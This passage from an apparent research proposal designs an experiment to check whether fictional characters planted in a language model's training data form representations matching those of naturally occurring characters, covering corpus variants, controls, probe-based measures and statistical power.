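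OLMo's training data is also public and is more recent. Researchers could train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of it, matching the scale of the smaller models that Minder and colleagues trained with a synthetic persona. At six operations per parameter per token, one run takes about 10²¹ operations, or a little over 700 hours on a single H100 chip at 40% of peak speed.

The researchers would choose forty minor fictional characters, each mentioned 1,000 to 3,000 times in the training text. Someone has to read a sample of the passages as well as count names, since "Mrs Norris" is an aunt in *Mansfield Park* and a cat in the Harry Potter books. The model also has to describe each character's traits better than chance, or there is no natural representation to match.

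Readers would then rate every real character on twelve traits, and the researchers would invent a counterpart with the same ratings but a different name, occupation and story. Half of the pairs should have ordinary combinations of traits, and the rest should have combinations to which the original model gives a low probability, because a match is harder to get in those cases.

The names need matching too. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applied a probe for cities to a Qwen model before any fine-tuning. The probe gave real cities an average probability of 0.91, invented names made from mixed word-pieces 0.71, and random identifiers 0.29. An odd name could therefore produce a mismatch even before the model is trained on the character. Giving the same name to a villain in one run and a hero in another would separate the effect of the name from that of the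 traits.

Each invented character should have about as many mentions as its counterpart. A typical minor character gets about 2,000, which 400 documents with five mentions each would match. The usual 40,000 documents would give 200,000, a hundred times as many. At 400 documents each, all forty characters together would need about 8 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the training text.

**Early and late planting.** There would be three versions of the pretraining corpus:

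- the original text, without the invented characters
- the original text with the invented characters' documents scattered throughout
- the original text without any document that mentions ten of the real characters.

For late planting, the researchers would take a model trained on the original text and fine-tune it on the same documents about the invented characters, mixed with an equal amount of web text. Planting forty characters at once makes the data fairly varied, so the researchers should also plant eight of them one at a time, as is usual in current work.

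The model pretrained without the documents about the ten real characters would later be fine-tuned on them. Models would then learn the same characters either in pretraining or in fine-tuning, from human-written text in both cases. Deleting a character's documents also deletes the rest of the cast, so none of these ten should share a book with the other thirty. With three random seeds for each version of the corpus, the nine pretraining runs would take about 6,400 hours on one chip.

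As in any study of a fine-tuning shift, the controls for the late-planted models need to include neutral documents in the same format and documents with shuffled traits. Every model also needs a control set of invented names that appear in no document.

**Measures.** The researchers should publish the measures before training, including the layer, which they can choose using the real characters alone. A character's vector would be the average activation at the end of a fixed set of neutral sentences containing its name, minus the average for all names. Each comparison would be between characters in the same model, since two separately pretrained models may use different directions. There would be three measures:

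- the error of trait probes trained on the real characters, leaving out the one that matches the character being tested
- the share of the vector's squared length that lies outside the main directions along which real characters differ
- for late planting, how the original model describes the counterpart after its activations are replaced with the planted character's.

The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as a match. For example, planted characters might count as matching if the probes' error on them is at most 20% larger than on held-out real characters, with the whole confidence interval below that limit. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, because a small or noisy study would nearly always fail to find one.

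| Measure | Selection | Recombination | Separate structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait scores, ordinary characters | As accurate as for real characters | As accurate as for real characters | Like those of unknown names |
| Trait scores, unusual characters | Closer to the nearest familiar type | As accurate as for real characters | Like those of unknown names |
| Share outside the main directions | Similar to real characters | Similar to real characters | Much larger |
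| Planted activations in the original model | It describes a familiar type | It describes the planted traits | It describes nobody in particular |

Comparing early and late planting would help explain a mismatch. If the invented characters match real ones only after early planting, the timing or concentration of the late data caused the mismatch. If they match after neither, but the ten deleted characters match after late planting, the machine-written documents are the more likely cause.

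These tests would establish whether the representations match, but not whether a match means that findings about planted characters apply to natural personas. To test that, the researchers should choose a few findings of the kind that people draw from planted characters and measure them on both members of every pair. Examples include how much removing a cruelty direction softens the character's replies and how often the character abandons an opinion when challenged. The researchers could then check whether the findings agree more closely in pairs whose representations match more closely. Forty pairs would give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43. If the effect of removing the direction carried over only in well-matched pairs, a match would be a useful guide for that kind of finding. If the findings carried over equally well in badly matched pairs, researchers could stop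 using representational similarity to judge whether such findings apply to natural personas.
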